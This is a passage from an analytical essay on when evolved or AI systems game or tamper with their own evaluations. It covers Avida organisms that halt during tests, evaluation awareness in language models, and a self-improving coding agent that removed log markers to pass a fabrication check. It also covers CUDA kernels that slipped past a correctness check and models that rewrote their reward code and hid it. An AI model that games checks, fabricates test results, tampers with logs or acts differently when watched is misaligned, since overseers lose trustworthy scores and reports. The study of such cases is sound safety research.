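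Halting for particular numbers need not reduce an organism's replication much. Avida's inputs were originally 16 binary digits (bits) long, and Ofria and Wilke lengthened them to 32 after organisms evolved to guess answers, which was often quicker than working them out. If an organism halts only for one exact 32-bit number, it will halt by accident about once in 4.3 billion random inputs. If it checks just the last bit, it will halt for half of them. Each extra bit it checks halves its accidental halts, so selection would favour a more exact check.

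### Doing the task half the time

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. The organisms now only sometimes did the calculations that raised their speed.

Lehman and colleagues give the example of an organism that does such a task half the time. If it gets one chance to do the task in the test and one in the main population, there are three possible results:

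| Does the task in the test | Does the task in the population | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | 1/2 | Removed |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | Passes the test slow, then runs fast |
| No | No | 1/4 | Passes the test slow and stays slow |

The quarter in the second row is ½ × ½. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that skipping the task in the test doesn't change how likely the organism is to do it afterwards. This is reasonable if the organism starts afresh each time with newly drawn numbers.

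Lehman and colleagues write that half of the organisms would survive and then replicate faster. That is close to right if an organism gets several chances to do the task after the test. With four chances, 15 out of 16 survivors would do it at least once.

For an organism that does the task with probability p, the chance of passing slow and then running fast is

(1 − p) × p,

which is never more than a quarter and reaches a quarter when p is one half. In the first round, an organism could pass every test and run fast every time afterwards, because the constant numbers distinguished the test from the main population. Without any such difference, an organism that does the task more often outside the test also does it more often in the test.

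This strategy also loses many offspring. If every offspring carries a mutation and is compared with a parent that passed as slow, Avida removes half of them. The organism then has to replicate more than twice as fast on average to leave more surviving offspring than one that never does the task. Since it does the task only half the time, the task has to more than triple its speed. At lower mutation rates fewer offspring are tested, so a smaller gain is enough. Avida gives larger speed rewards for harder calculations, so gains of this size are at least plausible.

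Repeating the test would have caught most of these organisms. One that does the task half the time has about a one in 1,000 chance of skipping it in ten tests in a row. But repetition would not have caught the first-round organisms, which halted every time they received the constant numbers.

Ofria's final fix was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Survival now depended on an organism's replication rate in the population itself, so replicating slowly only in a separate test no longer helped.

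### An accurate test and a false result

In this experiment, an organism's observed reward is whether it passes the test, and its intended reward is whether it would pass if the test reflected its replication speed in the population. The first-round organisms therefore tampered under the outcome criterion. They also meet the strong form, since an organism that behaved the same way in the test and in the population would have been removed.

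The second round is less clear. An organism that does the task half the time does it as often in the test as outside, so the test is accurate on average and a false pass is luck. Everitt and colleagues' model of corrupted rewards excludes ordinary noise of this kind. But the noise did not average out here, because Avida kept the organisms that happened to be slow during the test and removed the others. This resembles the evolved radio, which could score well if its frequency happened to be steady during a short measurement.

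The organisms survived by halting in the test. They affected the result only through their own replication, which the test was supposed to measure, and did not influence the test inputs, the measurement of their speed or the comparison with their parents. Halting therefore doesn't count as tampering under the incentive criterion, for the same reason that opening the wrong drawer didn't.

The external mechanism criterion again depends on what the measurement was for. If it was meant to give an organism's replication rate in the test environment, it was correct. If it was meant to stand in for the rate in the population, the organisms broke the connection between the two, since the measured rate stayed at zero however fast they replicated elsewhere. The second interpretation is stronger here than it was for Layzell's gate, because Ofria plainly cared about the population and the organisms themselves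 stopped replicating, whereas Layzell had attached the oscilloscope to the gate himself. However, it would count any evolved difference between test behaviour and later behaviour as interference with the measurement, even though the measuring process stayed the same. The first interpretation therefore seems better, and under it the organisms gamed the test but did not tamper with it.

### Whether responding to a cue is enough

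The internal mechanism criterion requires something in the system to track the measuring process, and nothing in the radio or the file-deleting program seems to have done so. The first-round organisms are the strongest evolutionary case under this criterion because they responded to a feature of the measurement, and their response let them pass it.

A system can respond to a regularity in its inputs without distinguishing a test from other conditions. Lehman and colleagues also describe simulated agents meant to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters had presented food and poison alternately, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed the result of their last choice. The alternating order helped these networks choose correctly but did not distinguish a test from anything else, whereas the constant numbers in Ofria's test appeared almost nowhere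 else.

One argument for counting the organisms is that selection kept their response because the numbers marked the test. A small bird that freezes when a hawk-shaped shadow passes is responding to a shadow, but biologists would still say it detects hawks, because the response evolved as a defence against hawks. By the same reasoning, the organisms detected the test.

The argument against is that the numbers were the only part of the test they are known to have responded to. Three experiments on a saved first-round organism, with no further evolution, would show how far its response went:

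- Give it the old test numbers in the main population. If it halts there, it is responding to the numbers wherever they appear.
- Replace the test numbers with a different constant set. If it replicates at full speed and fails, it has no other way of detecting the test.
- Keep the test and its numbers but stop removing fast mutants. If it still halts, its response doesn't depend on what the test is used for.

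The organism would probably halt in the first and third experiments and fail the test in the second. Ofria's switch to random inputs was close to the second experiment, and Lehman and colleagues report that it helped. Avida can trace an organism's code line by line as it runs, which would show how the numbers stopped the copying.

The second round weakens the case further. The inputs no longer distinguished the test from the main population, so organisms couldn't have used them to detect the test. Some still passed and then replicated quickly, so a false result didn't require recognizing the test.

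The same code could even have produced both behaviours. A hypothetical organism might skip a task whenever the last bit of its input is 1. If the constant test number ends in 1, the organism skips the task in every test and seems to recognise when it is being tested. Once the test numbers are random, it skips the task half the time, both in and outside the test, and seems to be taking a chance. A real organism may have used a more exact check, but the example shows how simple the code behind the first-round behaviour could be. The second-round organisms don't meet the internal criterion, and the first-round organisms meet it only if tracking one feature of the test counts as tracking the test.

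### Language models that recognise tests

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes models that searched for grading scripts and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Removing their awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Another Hobbhahn talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, reports evaluation awareness rates of 54 to 80 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The effect of this awareness on behaviour is disputed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

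Researchers can look for a representation of testing inside these models and then alter it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that models' internal activity often distinguishes tests from ordinary use even when their answers barely do. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found neurons whose activity changed when a model wrote that it was being tested. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at their usual level for other text, the share of responses that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent, depending on the model and the test, to at most 1.4 per cent. Altering randomly chosen neurons had little effect. Altering neurons identified with one set of test questions also reduced mentions of testing on other sets, which suggests that these neurons respond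 to more than one particular cue. Ofria's test of digital organisms could not have shown this, because it had only one known cue.

Even this method doesn't establish that awareness of the test causes the change in behaviour. When Feng and colleagues altered the neurons in one model, QwQ-32B, the model also refused fewer harmful requests, including in responses that had never mentioned a test. Among those responses, altering 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, while altering random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 per cent. Some of the same neurons contribute directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the overall drop in refusals disappeared, although the model still rarely mentioned being tested.

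## Code-evolving AI systems that interfered with their own scores

GenProg changed programs by shuffling instructions at random, so there was no motive behind the variant that deleted the answer files. In newer systems, a language model writes each change, and the system selects which of the changed programs to build on. The changes are readable code, often with comments, and the model sometimes writes out its reasoning. This gives us evidence about motive that we could not get from the robots, circuits and digital organisms.

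### Removing the markers a check relied on

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent is named after a theoretical machine that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but it uses a test score instead of a proof. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and the Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. Only the code changes. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code. The researchers' program then scores the new variant. In the main experiment, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software tasks, rose from 20 to 50 per cent in 80 rounds.

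In a separate experiment, the researchers had the system try to fix one of its own faults. When the model had a very long history to read, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

The search for a cure lasted 150 rounds, and each variant attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task it could earn two points:

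- one if the log contained no fabricated tool use
- another, available only after the first, if the agent used tools in all its calls to the model.

The score was the average over the three tasks. The agent's code wrote markers into the log whenever it really used a tool, and a checking program detected fabrication by searching the model's own text for those markers. A marker there meant that the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking program while the agent edited its code.

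Variant 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. The second replaced the lines that logged the markers with lines that recorded the same information in a different format. This did not stop the fabrication. Presumably the fabricated calls no longer contained markers because the log had none for the model to copy, so the check found nothing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by the company that co-developed the system, credits the discovery to the archive, which keeps a traceable record of every change. The post mentions "some cases" of removed markers, but the paper documents one.

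The post also describes the fabricated test results themselves as a hack of the reward function. That seems wrong for the main experiment. SWE-bench scores are based on tests of the finished code, not on the agent's account of it, so a false report of passing tests did not raise the score. Its only effect was that the agent then treated its changes as tested.

Removing the markers is a much clearer case. It produced a false perfect score, so it was tampering under the outcome criterion, including the strong form if the baseline is the same agent with its markers left in. It meets the incentive criterion because it raised the score by a route that bypassed the fault:

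variant's code → markers in the log → check → score

It also meets the external mechanism criterion. The intended range is clear because Zhang and colleagues had ruled this exploit out in advance, whereas most of the designers in earlier cases had to decide afterward whether an exploit was out of bounds.

The runner-up, variant 96, is harder to judge. It scored 1.67, and the researchers considered it honest. Its lineage first improved the logging and later removed fabricated tool use from the model's text whenever no tool had run. This keeps false results from misleading the agent's later steps, but it also removes the text that the checking program searches, so the variant could pass that part of the check while the model fabricated as often as before. The second scoring point is a partial safeguard, since only pretending to use a tool shouldn't earn it. A variant would score 1.67 by earning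 both points on two tasks and only the first point on the third.

### The model's edit and the search's choice

The model received no reward in this run for removing the markers, because its parameters were fixed and the higher score went to the new variant, not to the agent that wrote the change. If the model was trying to raise the score, it was because of its instructions and logs.

Variant 114 would have stayed in the archive without a false score, because the archive admits every variant that compiles and can still edit code, however badly it scores. But a higher score makes a variant more likely to become a parent, since the search selects parents roughly in proportion to their scores and favours those with fewer offspring. If selection were exactly proportional to score, a variant with a false 2.0 would be picked three times as often as one with a genuine 0.67 and the same number of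 offspring. The incentive to remove the markers therefore belongs to the model, code and selection together, much as the incentive in Layzell's experiments belonged to the circuits and the search.

Layzell's mutations were blind, so the score had an effect only after a circuit existed, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine the score can also influence which edit the model writes. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it did, since exploits like this one were more frequent when they did not hide the checking functions. Selection worked the same way in both conditions, so the difference probably arose when the model wrote its edits. But they give no rates, and a model that can see the checking code may also be able to edit it, and so have more chances to break it by accident.

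Later designs could change how selection treats such an edit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on all of a variant's descendants. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a variant that removed the markers could get credit for its descendants' false scores as well as its own.

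### Kernels that got past a correctness check

In February 2025 Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which several language models write candidate kernels, and an evaluation program compares each kernel's output with a reference program's and measures its speed. The next prompt shows the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest. Sakana AI reported speed-ups of 50 times or more on some tasks.

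A Twitter user who tested the kernels helped show that something was wrong. In its correction, Sakana AI wrote that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. The corrected paper puts this at a small percentage of cases, while the company's statement, quoted by Hackster.io in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), uses the phrase "in a number of cases". The company says it has since made the evaluation program more robust.

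Even a small percentage can do a lot of damage, because the search keeps the fastest kernel that passes. Suppose that 1 per cent of kernels avoid the check and the search tries 40 for a given task. The chance that at least one of them avoids it is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

A kernel that can skip the calculation is likely to be the fastest of the 40, and so to become the reported result.

The correction doesn't explain how the exploit worked, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a weakness that could explain it. KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana AI used, ran the reference program before the generated one, so a generated program could pick up the reference's results instead of computing its own. However the exploit worked, a kernel that avoids the check meets the same three criteria as variant 114. Its score is undeserved, it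 gets that score by bypassing the calculation, and the verdict on its correctness no longer depends on what it computes. The internal criterion can't be assessed, because the company's account includes no reasoning from the model that wrote the exploit.

Other kernels that the company has called cheating did not interfere with anything. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. Excluding flawed tasks, nearly 90 of them, reduced it to 1.49. One of the flawed tasks includes a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. In this task the list has only one number, x, so the softmax always gives

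exp(x) / exp(x) = 1.

The reference program does a long calculation before the softmax, but the result makes no difference because the softmax always outputs 1. The later steps only turn that 1 into another constant. The evolved kernel outputs this constant directly and runs 124 times as fast as the reference program. A comment in its code explains the shortcut. The kernel gives the right answer for every input to the task as written, so the flaw is in the task.

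Another kernel multiplies a table of numbers by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row. The reference program does this inefficiently, so the kernel appears 51 times as fast. Both scores were misleading measures of useful speed, which is enough to meet the outcome criterion. Neither kernel meets the incentive or external mechanism criteria, because neither affected the check or the timing.

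The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 is therefore a poor measure of tampering. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) presents it as part of a case of reward hacking and traces the problem to a failure to test kernels on inputs of other sizes. That diagnosis fits the diagonal-matrix kernel, whose printed code can overwrite part of the next row with zeros when the number of columns isn't a multiple of 128. The diagnosis doesn't fit the softmax kernel, which gives the correct answer for inputs of any size.

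The same ambiguity affects the largest measurements of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gave agents one set of tests and withheld another. The score improved on the public tests but not on the hidden ones in 73.8 per cent of KernelBench optimisations and 46.8 per cent of those on ALE-Bench, which covers algorithm design. Across the experiments, the rate rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. These figures are based on the outcome criterion, which counts a kernel tuned too closely to the public tests the same as one that disables the check. The study therefore measures how often the score misleads, without separating out tampering.

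A person or another model has to read the code to tell the two apart. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this for Sakana AI's published archive. For each of 59 problems, the review process started with the fastest kernel marked as correct and moved to the next fastest whenever it rejected one for gaming the benchmark or merely calling existing PyTorch functions.

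### Models that edited their own reward code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and the CUDA Engineer, selection could favour an exploit regardless of why the model wrote it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes an older experiment without such selection, in which the language models mentioned earlier rewrote their own reward functions after training on easier ways to cheat. The training began with flattering a user's political views and progressed to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the models access to a copy of their reward code, in a setting where the models had never been trained.

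The models tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those they also hid the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training the flattery away reduced the tampering substantially but did not eliminate it. Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was artificial. The researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the models that they were in training, and given them a scratchpad for private reasoning. Since then, tests with *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, have found explicit cases of similar behaviour in two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

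Rewriting the reward code changes how events are scored, so the edits meet the external mechanism criterion if we treat the copy as the real reward process. However, no training followed, so the edits gave the model no actual reward. Its tendency to make them must have come from earlier training and from how it interpreted the files.

The transcripts include the models' private reasoning, and readers disagreed about whether it showed intent. In these trials, the user had asked how many rounds of training had been run, and the reward code returned −10 for everything. One model deleted a file meant to prevent tampering, wrote that the file had been stopping it from hacking the reward, and set its reward to a million. Another raised its reward only from −10 to −9, reasoning that the user probably wanted to see progress, and told the user about the change. A third seemed to believe that changing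 the reward would reveal the number of training rounds. One reader who rated seven such transcripts called two fully malign, one partly malign, three partly benign, and one neither malign nor benign.

The score of −9 is false, and the code that produced it no longer followed the designers' rule. A model trying to maximize its reward would be unlikely to stop at −9, but that argument is about intent, so it affects only the internal verdict, not the external one.

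### What a written reason proves

The change that produced variant 114 came with the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers", which mentions the removal of the markers but doesn't explain it. Either an engineer tidying up the log or someone disguising an exploit as tidying could have written this comment.

Comments can also describe code incorrectly. In the diagonal-matrix kernel, a comment that the program writes only within bounds appears directly above the lines that write zeros out of bounds. The model may have misunderstood its own code or copied a phrase that usually accompanies code of this kind. Relying on comments to explain why a model wrote something would be at least as risky as relying on them to learn what the code does.

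Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence. If the reasoning mentions the check, the model had information about the check when it chose the edit. Nobody could establish that for the robot hand or the file-deleting program. But the reasoning may not have caused the edit, because a model can settle on an action and then produce a plausible justification, or imitate the many stories in its training data about machines that cheat. Reasoning that doesn't mention the check also proves little, especially if the model recognises when it is being tested.

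The broken instruction shows that the edit was prohibited, but it is also weaker evidence of motive than it looks. A model can overlook an instruction, particularly in a long prompt, and this experiment was run because the model became unreliable when it was given too much text.

An experiment could better show whether the score motivated the edit. Since the model's parameters were fixed, researchers could return to the step that produced variant 114 and have the model write the edit several hundred times. They could then repeat this with logs that no longer showed that fabricated tool use had cost the agent points. If the model removed the markers just as often, the edit was probably routine tidying, but if it removed them much less often, the score was part of the reason. This follows the test of intention by Ward and colleagues, which checks whether an agent would still act once the action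 no longer served the supposed goal. The changed logs might also make the model less likely to edit the logging at all, so the researchers should count how often it rewrote the logging but left the markers in place.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in August 2026 that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents also tried to tamper with logs, which such investigations rely on as evidence.

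METR has urged AI companies to find out which motives lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A transcript can suggest what the motives were, but finding out how they arose requires comparing models with different training, as Anthropic did with its helpful-only model.

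An innocent motive wouldn't exempt variant 114 under the outcome, incentive or external mechanism criteria, because its score would be just as false if the edit had been a mistake. Motive does matter under the internal criterion, and so it affects what repair is needed. If the model was tidying up, moving the markers into code that the agent can't edit should end the problem, but if it was trying to raise the score, the researchers should expect later variants to look for another way past the check.
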